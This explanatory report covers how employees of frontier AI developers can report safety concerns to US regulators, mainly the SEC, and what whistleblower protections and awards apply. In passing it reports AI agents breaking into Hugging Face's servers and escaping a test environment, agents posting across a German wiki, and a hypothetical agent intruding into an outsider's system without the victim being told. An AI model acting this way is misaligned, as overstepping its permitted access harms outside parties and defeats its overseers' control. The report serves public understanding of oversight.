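# Regulatory channels for reporting safety concerns about private AI developers

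## Why do AI employees need a government office to report to?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outsiders see little of what affects the safety of these models, such as a failed test, weak security or a decision to go ahead despite a warning, so employees are often the only people in a position to object. An employee who believes that a system is dangerous can tell a manager, a journalist or the public. But no US federal agency is responsible for hearing such complaints, so people who wanted to report to the government have had to use agencies that Congress created for other purposes. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained about the company's confidentiality terms to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws on selling and trading investments, according to *Right to Warn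 & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study from AIWI, an organisation that advises AI insiders.

A reporting channel is a government office that accepts concerns, together with its procedure for assessing them, passing them on or acting on them. This definition excludes company hotlines and newspapers.

### A place to report, protection, reward and power

People debating whistleblowing tend to confuse four different things. The first is having somewhere to report. The second is retaliation protection, a legal rule that forbids punishing someone for a report and gives that person a remedy. The third is a whistleblower award, a share of the penalties collected that goes to the person whose information led to them. The fourth is the power to act on the report by demanding documents, inspecting a site, imposing a fine or ordering a company to stop.

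Protection for whistleblowers, rewards, a hearing for their reports and the power to act on them can each exist without the others. A statute may protect an employee who reports to an office that employs no engineers, and an agency may accept complaints through a web form without having authority over the companies they concern. When Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, prepared a hearing on AI in October 2026, she said that whistleblowers "deserve to be protected, rewarded and heard" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). Her phrase leaves out the power to act, without which a report changes nothing unless the company chooses to change.

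An award paid out of fines also offers nothing to employees who report conduct that breaks no law. One of the bills before the Council would give whistleblowers a portion of the fines or penalties that the authorities recover from AI companies after reported violations, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

### Violation reports and danger reports

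That limit follows from the difference between violation reports and danger reports. A violation report is a report that someone has broken a law or regulation. A danger report is a report that something threatens public safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law. The same facts can support both. An investigator can check a violation report against a rule, but for a danger report must judge how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. For an AI system, that is a technical question on which specialists may disagree.

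American law heavily favours violation reports. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that the country has no single federal whistleblower law and that protections for private-sector workers generally cover specific forms of wrongdoing, which most warnings about AI safety do not allege. They favour a pending Senate bill that would protect an employee who discloses a "substantial and specific" danger. This wording addresses the reasonable worry that an office required to accept every expression of unease would soon be overwhelmed and have no basis for triage, the first assessment of how urgent a report is and who should handle it.

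Employees of private companies have far fewer official statements to compare with what they know from the inside than employees of listed companies do. A company listed on a stock exchange must file regular public reports with the securities regulator. In securities law, a private company is one that does not file such reports and whose shares do not trade on a public exchange, though it may still sell shares to selected investors. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to the Associated Press, so this may change for their employees.

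### How the problem became public

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, working mostly on forecasting. He resigned in April 2024, convinced that the company was neglecting safety in its hurry to build more capable systems. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising the company. His refusal put at risk the OpenAI equity he had already earned. He estimated it at about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets later put its value at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI.

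On 17 May the news site Vox published the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement. They barred departing employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to the passage of the article reproduced in Willison (2024). Anyone who declined to sign could lose all vested equity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's equity and that he had not known what was happening (Pixel Envy, *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved the provision. OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

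This dispute was about what people could lose by speaking out. Publicity largely settled it, but did not resolve where anyone should take a technical concern. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI and was not yet sure what he would want to say.

On 4 June 2024, eleven current or former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, as Time noted. The letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), argued that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. Ordinary whistleblower protections did not help, the signatories wrote, because "they focus on illegal activity" and the law did not yet regulate many of the risks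 that worried them.

The signatories asked the companies for four commitments:

- to make and enforce no agreement that bars risk-related criticism, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous process through which staff can raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise;
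- to support a culture of open criticism, with due protection for trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the last commitment, the signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed, and claimed the freedom to go public only until then. A working channel would therefore help the companies too, because it would remove much of the case for leaking. But the letter was addressed to companies, which can promise to let their staff talk to regulators but cannot provide a regulator that understands the subject and has authority over it.

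OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and pointed to its "Integrity Line", which had let employees raise concerns anonymously since April 2024. The people who run internal lines know the systems and can fix a fault the same day. But internal lines also leave the company to judge its own conduct. The signatories had complained about this, saying that their confidentiality agreements let them speak freely only to the firms that might be at fault.

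A dispute that broke out in October 2026 shows how reporting to an outside evaluator can fail. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit evaluation organisation that investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development platform, that July. He wrote that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI told him orally it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the decisions were "not about raising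 safety concerns or speaking out". Neither side has published enough for an outsider to decide between them. On either account, though, the company decided what its staff could tell the evaluator and enforced that decision. Only a statute can take that decision away from the company, and statutes generally do so for reports to public authorities.

### Coxon's warning and the objection to it

The most widely read warning so far came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026, writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The post had over 150 million views within two days. Coxon said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity there would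 have vested.

On 5 October he testified at the New York City Council's hearing. He told the members that developers do not know how to prevent models from forming goals of their own and lack the safeguards to stop models acting on such goals. The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* quotes him at length. He asked for a slowdown in developing the most advanced models. Menin had encouraged other current and former employees to come forward, on the record or in confidence. A city legislature can hear such people, publish their testimony and pass local laws, but it has no technical inspectors to send into a laboratory. The council also had difficulty securing attendance. Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce a subpoena against SpaceX's AI unit, which had not complied with requests to appear.

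Several journalists objected that Coxon had disclosed no wrongdoing. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, called his post vague and said it lacked proof or specific examples that the public and regulators could act on. She quoted Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company because he revealed no non-public information about their practices. In 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* also found the Right to Warn group's charges thin, but mentioned that the signatories' agreements with their employers might have forbidden them to say more.

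The objection describes the situation correctly, and Coxon's own words support it. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would make companies cut corners later. This is hard to reconcile with his charge that neither company is acting responsibly, unless the charge is about the race itself.

The objection's implications are less obvious because it combines two complaints, the lack of evidence and the lack of a particular culprit. Forlini wanted emails, screenshots and examples of leaders who disregarded warning signs. An employee who publishes such things risks a lawsuit and may also reveal a security hole to attackers. Even Kokotajlo, who refused the exit agreement, was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined. An office that could receive documents in confidence would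 ease this problem, though outsiders don't know whether Coxon had any to give.

An inspector at a government reporting office could not have resolved Coxon's concern, because he had no specific culprit to name. On a complaint form, an employee has to state who did what, when, and against which rule. Coxon would have written that a whole industry is building systems it cannot control, under competitive pressure that no single company can escape. That is a problem for legislators, so a legislative hearing was arguably the right place to raise it. His case is therefore weak evidence that AI employees need a reporting channel. An employee who can name the system, the test and the defect, and still finds no agency with a duty to investigate, would be much stronger evidence.

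### Three test cases

Three hypothetical cases show the limits of that narrower area. Each involves an employee of a private frontier AI developer in the United States.

In Case A, an evaluator is preparing a cyber test, in which a model tries to break into computers on a network that should be isolated from the outside world. She thinks the isolation is inadequate, but her managers disagree. Nothing has happened and no one has broken a rule, so she can make only a danger report. Sayidali and colleagues imagine someone in nearly this position before the Hugging Face break-in, in which an OpenAI model got out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. They conclude that it is unclear whether the law would protect that person. Besides legal protection, she needs an office with someone who can assess the set-up before the test runs.

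In Case B, the company told investors that it had completed a safety evaluation, but internal records show that it had not. The employee has documents, and a lawyer with no knowledge of AI can compare the company's statement with the records. This case is the natural candidate for a violation report, even though the evaluation might have found nothing wrong with the model had it been completed.

In Case C, an AI agent, a program that uses a model to take actions on computers by itself, has entered an outsider's computer system, and management has not told the victim. The harm has already begun, and the victim won't know to change passwords or look for stolen data. Whether the company has broken a law depends on how the rules on computer intrusion and on notifying victims treat an act that no human ordered. A milder incident has already occurred. OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that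 it had not publicly disclosed that its agents wrote to outside websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Independent researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers and rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history. They could do this because the wiki's edit history was public. Few private computer systems keep a public history, so an employee may be the only person who can tell the victim of an intrusion into one.

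## What can the SEC do with a safety complaint about a private company?

The SEC can investigate whether a private AI developer deceived the people who bought its shares or tried to keep its staff from reporting to the SEC, and it can seek penalties for either. Congress gave it no authority to decide whether a model is dangerous, so it can act on a safety complaint only if the complaint also alleges one of these violations.

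### Why private companies are within reach

Federal securities fraud provisions cover sales of securities in private companies as well as listed ones. Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 forbids fraud in the offer or sale of any security. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 forbids deception in connection with buying or selling any security, expressly including those not registered on an exchange. The SEC's Rule 10b-5, issued under section 10(b), prohibits schemes to defraud, untrue statements of material fact, and half-truths, which mislead by leaving something out.

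A private developer sells securities each time it raises money from venture funds or corporate partners. Employees also sell securities when they sell their equity back to the company or to outside investors. The SEC considers even a simple agreement for future equity, a contract start-ups use to raise money before they set a share price, to be a security. It took that position in its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2026) against GenesisAI, a start-up discussed below.

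Many of these sales leave a public record. A company that relies on Regulation D, the usual exemption for private offerings, must notify the SEC on Form D within 15 days of the first sale. The form gives the company's name, its executives and directors, the sum it hopes to raise and the exemption it claims, but nothing about its technology. *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee*, a guide by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the OpenAI complainants, tells employees that an unlisted company may still fall under the SEC's whistleblower programme if it has filed a Form D. The form is useful evidence that a sale happened and when, but the fraud provisions apply even if the company has not filed one.

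### What the SEC must prove

To win a case over a false statement to investors, the SEC has to establish four things:

- someone offered, sold or bought a security, and the statement had a connection with that transaction;
- the statement was untrue, or it was a half-truth;
- the fact at issue was material;
- the speaker was at fault.

Under Rule 10b-5, the SEC must show intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. Under section 17(a)(2), which covers obtaining money through a false statement, carelessness is enough. The SEC does not have to show that any investor relied on the statement or lost money, though investors who sue for themselves generally must show both.

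A safety case would probably depend on materiality. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) it added that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on how probable the event is and how large its effect on the company would be. Harm to the public therefore counts only to the extent that it would also reduce the value of the investment. For example, if a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of an accident that would halve its value, the expected loss is $500 million, which is a large sum but only 0.5% of the company's value. Courts do not decide cases by such a formula, and a jury might well think the accident important.

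The SEC also has more difficulty acting on a complaint when the developer has said nothing about the safety problem. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence does not breach the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with false statements, although a half-truth does. A private developer has no regular reports to file, so it can choose to say very little.

The SEC has sued private companies under these provisions, including the blood-testing company Theranos in 2018. A recent AI example is GenesisAI, which planned a marketplace for AI services and raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors. In August 2026 the SEC sued the company and its former chief executive, Archil Cheishvili, under section 17(a)(2), alleging negligence rather than intent to deceive. According to the SEC's unproven allegations, they forecast revenue of up to $250 million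 for 2024 when they had no agreements with customers, and the company took in about $40,000 that year. The SEC also says they advertised over 25 "partnerships" that were only non-binding memoranda. It is seeking an injunction, repayment of the gains, a penalty and a ban on Cheishvili serving as a company officer or director.

GenesisAI's alleged misstatements were about revenue, valuation and customers. In April 2025, the SEC brought a case over claims about the technology itself. It accused Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, of telling investors that AI completed users' purchases when human workers were doing much of the work by hand. The same legal test would apply to a claim that a model is safe, but the SEC would need to show that investors care about safety as well as about whether the product works.

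### The 2024 complaint against OpenAI

The OpenAI complainants took a different path, one that did not require them to prove fraud. Their lawyer, Stephen M. Kohn, filed a formal complaint on behalf of one or more current or former employees, followed by a letter of 1 July 2024 to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair. The letter became public on 13 July, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) records. It attacked four features of OpenAI's agreements with its staff, which Luskin (2024), in *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*, sets out:

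- non-disparagement clauses that made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC;
- a requirement to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities;
- confidentiality clauses that covered the agreements themselves, although these contained unlawful terms;
- a waiver of the compensation that Congress had intended for whistleblowers.

The main legal basis was Rule 21F-17(a), which the SEC adopted to protect the whistleblower programme that Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. An SEC lawyer can identify a breach by reading a contract, without knowing anything about AI or first proving that the company defrauded investors.

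The complaint therefore suited the SEC well, but it concerned the silencing of employees, not the danger of any model. In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, his public account of the filing, Kohn (2024) said he had sought an investigation into the agreements and also into the "underlying issues or misconduct" that they might have deterred employees from disclosing. The statement describes no unsafe model, failed test or false claim to investors. To pursue the second request, an investigator would have had to start by asking employees what they had been afraid to say.

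In the same week, on 12 July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety team had hurried through tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date in May. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has campaigned against restrictive non-disclosure agreements for over a decade, raised both the testing and OpenAI's agreements in a letter to Sam Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) recounted the story about testing, but none of the letter's three questions was about GPT-4o. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms; how many requests employees had made since 2023 for permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had allowed the disclosures; and how many SEC investigations the company had faced in that time, on what basis and with what outcome. He set a deadline of 15 August.

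OpenAI and the SEC did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the complaint, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. OpenAI had already begun changing its exit agreements in May, after the press exposed them. In October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns, which states that employees have the right to report to government agencies such as the SEC. AIWI reviewed the policy and warned that its promises against retaliation may not be legally binding.

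AIWI reports that it is not public whether the SEC acted on the complaint. Outsiders can infer little from this, because the SEC investigates confidentially and often closes investigations without an announcement. It may have reviewed OpenAI's contracts and found the changes sufficient, or it may never have opened an investigation. The complaint also cannot be given much credit for the new exit terms, which OpenAI had promised before Kohn's letter became public.

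### The Monolith precedent

Kohn had a recent precedent for applying Rule 21F-17 to a private company. In September 2023 the SEC (2023) announced a settlement with Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska. Between February 2020 and March 2023, Monolith used separation agreements that required certain departing employees to give up any whistleblower award. The company agreed to pay $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings. An SEC regional director said that "both private and public companies" must not discourage employees from talking to SEC staff. According to NYU's *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company*, the SEC had previously charged no private companies under the rule except brokers and investment advisers.

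Monolith's agreements, which 22 people signed, let former employees report to the SEC and other agencies but made them give up any whistleblower award, according to the law firm Willkie. The agreements that OpenAI's complainants described also required the company's consent before an employee spoke to the authorities, which is a more direct obstacle to reporting. If that description was accurate, the complainants had a strong case.

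The Monolith settlement is a limited precedent because no judge ruled on whether the SEC had read the rule correctly, and because the penalty was tiny by the standards of a frontier developer that raises billions of dollars. The SEC took into account that Monolith had already written to its former employees that the agreements did not limit their awards. Such a letter may matter more than the fine to someone who has signed an unlawful agreement. Kohn wanted both from OpenAI. Luskin reports that he asked the SEC to make AI companies tell current and former staff that the improper terms were void, and to fine the companies even if they had since corrected their contracts.

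The SEC has continued to enforce the rule, bringing a record 11 cases under it in the year to September 2024, according to Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program*. *Foot Locker Fine Illustrates SEC's Whistleblower Priorities* (Richman, 2026) reports that the SEC fined the retailer $148,000 in May 2026 over separation agreements that waived whistleblower awards. A frontier developer that still uses such a clause is taking a legal risk, even if it is private.

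### Filing a complaint

Anyone can send the SEC a tip through its online portal. The agency asks for "specific, timely and credible" information about possible violations of federal securities law (SEC, *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*). A whistleblower can remain anonymous by hiring a lawyer, who files the tip and handles all communication with the staff. According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a whistleblower must eventually reveal their identity to the SEC to collect an award, though not to the public. Filing anonymously may offer little protection to an employee on a small safety team if only three people had access to a document attached to the tip.

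Enforcement staff triage tips, and can drop a tip, add it to an existing file or open an investigation. With the Commission's authorisation, they can also compel the company to hand over documents and its managers to testify, which an internal hotline cannot do. But the staff are looking for securities violations. In the year to September 2025, whistleblowers most often labelled their tips as market manipulation (28%), fraud in the sale of securities (27%), corporate disclosures and finances (11%) or crypto assets (7%), according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

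The volume of tips is also a problem. Two people sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 that the SEC received that year. Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) gives the latest totals, and National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* compares them with those of earlier years. The table below combines their figures with those of the SEC, Mondaq and Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*.

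| Year to 30 September | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tips received | about 18,000 | about 25,000 | about 27,000 | about 26,000 |
| Tips from the same two people | nearly 7,000 | over 14,000 | about 12,000 | – |
| People who received awards | 68 | 47 | 48 | 65 |
| Total awards | about $600 million | $255 million | about $60 million | about $158 million |
| Enforcement actions | 784 | 583 | 456 | 348 |

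SEC enforcement actions have fallen by more than half in three years, which the agency attributes to a deliberate focus on serious fraud and harm to investors. It has also lost hundreds of enforcement staff in two years, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that whistleblower lawyers say AI is producing a surge of tips. A complaint that needs a specialist to explain why it matters is at a disadvantage among them.

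### What the whistleblower can earn

A whistleblower qualifies for an award if they voluntarily give the SEC original information that leads to a successful action with sanctions of more than $1 million. The award is between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects. Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should get the full 30% if it expects that amount to be no more than $5 million. The presumption applies only if the whistleblower did not share in the misconduct, delay their report unreasonably or interfere with the company's internal reporting system, and the SEC can set it aside if they gave little help. Suppose the employee in Case B, who can show that the company falsely claimed to have completed a safety evaluation, provides the decisive evidence and the SEC collects $10 million. Her award could range from $1 million to $3 million, and under the presumption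 she would probably receive $3 million. If the SEC collected $20 million, the maximum would be $6 million, so the presumption would not apply and the SEC would choose an amount between $2 million and $6 million.

The $1 million threshold applies to the sanctions ordered, but the SEC calculates the award from the money collected. The SEC's report for 2025 mentions a whistleblower who saved its staff a great deal of time but received nothing, because the agency had collected nothing from the defendant.

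Under the same rule, most people who report only an unlawful contract receive no award. The penalties against Monolith and Foot Locker were both far below $1 million. But J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million in January 2024 over agreements that made it harder for its clients to go to the SEC, and a whistleblower whose tip led to a case of that size could claim between $1.8 million and $5.4 million.

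A few large awards make up most of the money paid. Wang calculated that by August 2026, three people had received nearly 90% of that year's total. In the year to September 2025, the SEC issued final orders denying awards to 275 people and granted awards to 48. It refuses claims from people whose information its staff never used, or who came forward only after investigators had asked them about the subject.

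Employees who go to the press first also risk losing their award. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the SEC's refusal to pay a man who had told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme but gave the SEC the same information only when its investigation was well under way, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*. The ruling matters to AI employees because they have so far tended to go public.

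### Cases A and B before the SEC

The evaluator in Case A thinks her company is about to run a cyber test on a poorly isolated network. The company sells securities, so the SEC has jurisdiction over what it tells investors. But she has no false statement to report. If the company has told investors nothing about how it isolates its tests, its silence is not fraud.

Her case is stronger if the company has told investors that it runs every such test in isolation. The Hugging Face break-in would also help her argue that a reasonable investor would care whether it does. The company would answer that its managers honestly judged the isolation adequate. To win, the SEC would have to show that this technical judgment was wrong and at least careless. None of this could happen before the test. SEC investigations commonly take months or years, and the emergency orders the agency seeks from courts,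 such as asset freezes, protect investors' money.

The Dodd-Frank Act allows the SEC to share a whistleblower's information with the Justice Department and certain other authorities without giving up confidentiality, but only if the SEC first decides that sharing is necessary to carry out the securities laws and protect investors. The SEC has no obligation to find an agency that could assess the network she warned about, or to do so by the day of the test.

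Case B, in which the company falsely claimed to have completed an evaluation, fits the SEC's work much better. An investigator would first establish whether the statement was connected to a sale of shares, which is easy if it appeared in a presentation for a funding round and harder if it appeared only in a blog post. Fault should not be very hard to prove, because carelessness is enough under section 17(a)(2) and someone at the company knew how far the evaluation had got.

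The remaining issue is materiality, where the company could argue that investors cared about growth and would have paid the same price, particularly if completing the evaluation would have revealed no problems. The employee's lawyer could reply that business customers ask for these evaluations, that a failure could delay a launch, and that the company would be unlikely to mention the evaluation to investors if it thought they did not care. The lawyer's argument seems stronger if the company used the evaluation as a selling point than if it mentioned it in one line of a long document.

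Even if the SEC won Case B outright, the model might not be affected. The SEC could obtain a penalty, an order against further deception and perhaps a ban on an executive, but it could not make the company finish the evaluation or withdraw the model in the meantime. The company could comply with securities law by telling investors that it had released the model without completing the evaluation.

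A company's openness about danger can protect it against a fraud claim. To show the SEC why it should act urgently, Kohn quoted OpenAI's acknowledgement that AI carries risks of "drastic accidents" and that some risks are "existential". This is an effective argument for public concern, but in a fraud case OpenAI could cite the same words as proof that it had warned its investors.

### Is the SEC the safest route?

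Kohn believes the safest way to report safety concerns or violations in AI is an anonymous, confidential complaint to the SEC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, according to Luskin, who worked for his firm. The firm's guide lists "underlying safety concerns" among the matters that AI employees may be able to report. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, disagreed in a commentary published shortly after the complaint. It hoped the SEC would investigate, but objected that securities law protects whistleblowers only if they can link their AI safety concerns to securities violations.

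Kohn makes a strong case that going to the SEC protects the employee. The SEC accepts anonymous complaints, keeps identities confidential, overrides contracts that forbid reporting and may pay for useful information. An employee who sends the same documents to a journalist has none of these advantages. But they apply only when the complaint concerns a possible violation of securities law, and a complaint that is safe for the employee to make may not reduce the danger it describes.

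The CFTC adds little for most AI employees because they would need to report misconduct in commodity or derivatives trading, which is not a frontier developer's main business. Its awards have become more attractive, however. National Law Review's *CFTC Final Rule Establishes 30% Presumption for Some Whistleblower Awards* (2026) reports that, under a rule in force since 16 October 2026, the CFTC presumes the maximum award of 30% when it collects up to about $16.66 million.

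The Center for AI Policy is right about the need for a link to securities law, as Case A illustrates, but it overstated its case when it wrote that the protections in the Dodd-Frank Act and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act cannot extend to employees of private AI companies. In the Monolith settlement, the SEC applied a Dodd-Frank rule to protect a private company's employees, and that rule makes no exception for AI companies. The separate retaliation protection in Sarbanes-Oxley, however, mainly covers people who work at listed companies.

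Both sides had an interest in the positions they took. Kohn's firm earns its income representing whistleblowers and advertises the awards it has won for them, including one of almost $13.5 million. Lawyers in this field commonly work for a share of the award, so they have a financial reason to send clients to agencies that pay awards. The Center for AI Policy was campaigning for a new federal law, so it had reason to emphasise the gaps in existing ones. Kohn's interest calls for more caution, because an employee may act on his advice. Someone whose report is only about danger should ask a lawyer which false statement the SEC would investigate, and should be wary of a vague answer.

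A skilled lawyer can sometimes turn a report of a danger into a report of a violation by finding a claim to investors that the danger contradicts. The drawback is that the complaint then begins with what the company told investors and when, and the technical defect becomes supporting evidence. The people who read it are mostly trained to investigate financial misconduct. The SEC (2026) reported that in the year to September 2026 its enforcement division hired technologists and data specialists as well as lawyers and accountants, and opened an Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics. But that office's task is to use AI to detect misconduct in the markets, not to judge whether AI models are safe.

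The SEC can consult other regulators on some technical subjects that its own staff cannot judge. For example, it signed an agreement with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to coordinate on disclosures by life-sciences companies. If an employee alleges that a drug company misled investors about a clinical trial, SEC lawyers can consult the FDA, which employs scientists and has authority over the drug. No federal regulator has comparable authority over AI models, so the lawyers have no such agency to consult when a complaint concerns an AI evaluation.

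## What changes when an AI developer sells shares to the public?

When an AI developer lists its shares, its employees gain legal protection for reporting fraud to their managers. The company must also publish detailed statements, which employees can compare with what they know. But the SEC gains no authority over the company's models.

### Which developers are listed

SpaceX began trading on 12 June 2026, four months after it acquired Elon Musk's AI developer xAI (Bloomberg, *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO*, 2026). The AI business became SpaceXAI in July, and in October Musk announced that its name would change to SpaceXSI (Chu, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, 2026). Anthropic began trading on 19 November after raising about $81 billion by selling shares at $83 each (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*,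 2026). Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which has been listed since 2004.

OpenAI was still private in early December. In June it had applied to list its shares, and it planned to start trading in 2026, but it now aims for the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026).

### Two laws against retaliation

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 806 bars a listed company from punishing an employee for reporting what they reasonably believe to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a breach of an SEC rule or any federal law on fraud against shareholders. The employee can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor.

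An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and can go to federal court if the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days of the complaint. The remedies include reinstatement and back pay with interest. An arbitration clause in the employment contract cannot keep the case out of court. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the employee must prove that the report contributed to the employer's decision, but not that the employer meant to retaliate.

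Section 806 also covers subsidiaries whose results appear in a listed company's consolidated accounts. This matters for xAI because some of the AI staff may formally work for a subsidiary, given that Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names two "SpaceX Super Intelligence" companies as defendants. Those staff should still be protected, because Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that SpaceX's 2025 results cover its entire current business.

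Some contractors' employees are protected too. The two plaintiffs in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) had worked for private companies that advised or managed Fidelity's mutual funds, which filed public reports with the SEC but had no employees of their own. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that section 806 protects the employees of a public company's private contractors. An engineer at a private firm that Anthropic hires to test its models could therefore have a claim.

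Lower courts have read *Lawson* narrowly. In *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research* (2014), a federal court in Pennsylvania refused to protect a contractor's employee who said his employer was overbilling a listed client, because he had not reported fraud against the client's shareholders. OpenAI's staff might try to use *Lawson* because OpenAI supplies models to Microsoft, a listed company. But an employee who reported that OpenAI had misled its own investors would probably fail, because the report would not allege fraud against Microsoft's shareholders.

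Even at a listed company, section 806 gives little protection to someone who reports only a danger. In *Nielsen v. AECOM* (2014), a fire-safety engineer complained that colleagues were marking designs as reviewed when nobody had reviewed them properly. A federal appeals court rejected his case because he had not shown why a reasonable person would think this was fraud against shareholders. An AI evaluator who reports an incomplete test could face the same objection. Her case would be stronger if she told her manager in writing which statement to investors the test results contradicted, and why investors would care.

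The Dodd-Frank Act's own retaliation protection also covers employees of companies that are not listed. Employees have at least six years to sue, can go directly to federal court, and can recover twice their lost pay if they win. However, courts have allowed employers to force these claims into arbitration.

Dodd-Frank also protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the listed property company Digital Realty, said it had fired him after he told senior managers about suspected securities violations. He had not told the SEC, so the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) that he was not a whistleblower under the Act. Under the SEC's current rules, employees must report to the agency in writing before the retaliation happens, and must reasonably believe that the report concerns a possible securities violation.

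| | Anthropic employee | xAI employee | OpenAI employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's status, December 2026 | Listed | Part of SpaceX, which is listed | Private |
| Sarbanes-Oxley: fraud report to a manager | Protected | Protected | Generally not protected |
| Sarbanes-Oxley: fraud report to the SEC | Protected | Protected | Generally not protected |
| Dodd-Frank: fraud report to a manager only | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
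| Dodd-Frank: written fraud report to the SEC | Protected | Protected | Protected |

An OpenAI employee's legal protection can therefore depend on the order in which she makes reports. Suppose the employee in Case B, who has proof of a false claim to investors, works there. If she raises it internally first, as most companies ask their staff to do, and OpenAI fires her the next day, neither federal law helps her. At Anthropic she could sue under Sarbanes-Oxley. That protection is recent, because the duties that bring a company within section 806 begin when its SEC registration takes effect, not when it files a confidential draft. An Anthropic employee fired over an internal report in October would probably have had no claim either.

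### Statements that insiders can check

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement. This includes a prospectus that describes the business and its "risk factors", the things that could reduce the value of the investment. Anthropic published its filing on 26 October. The risk factors took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

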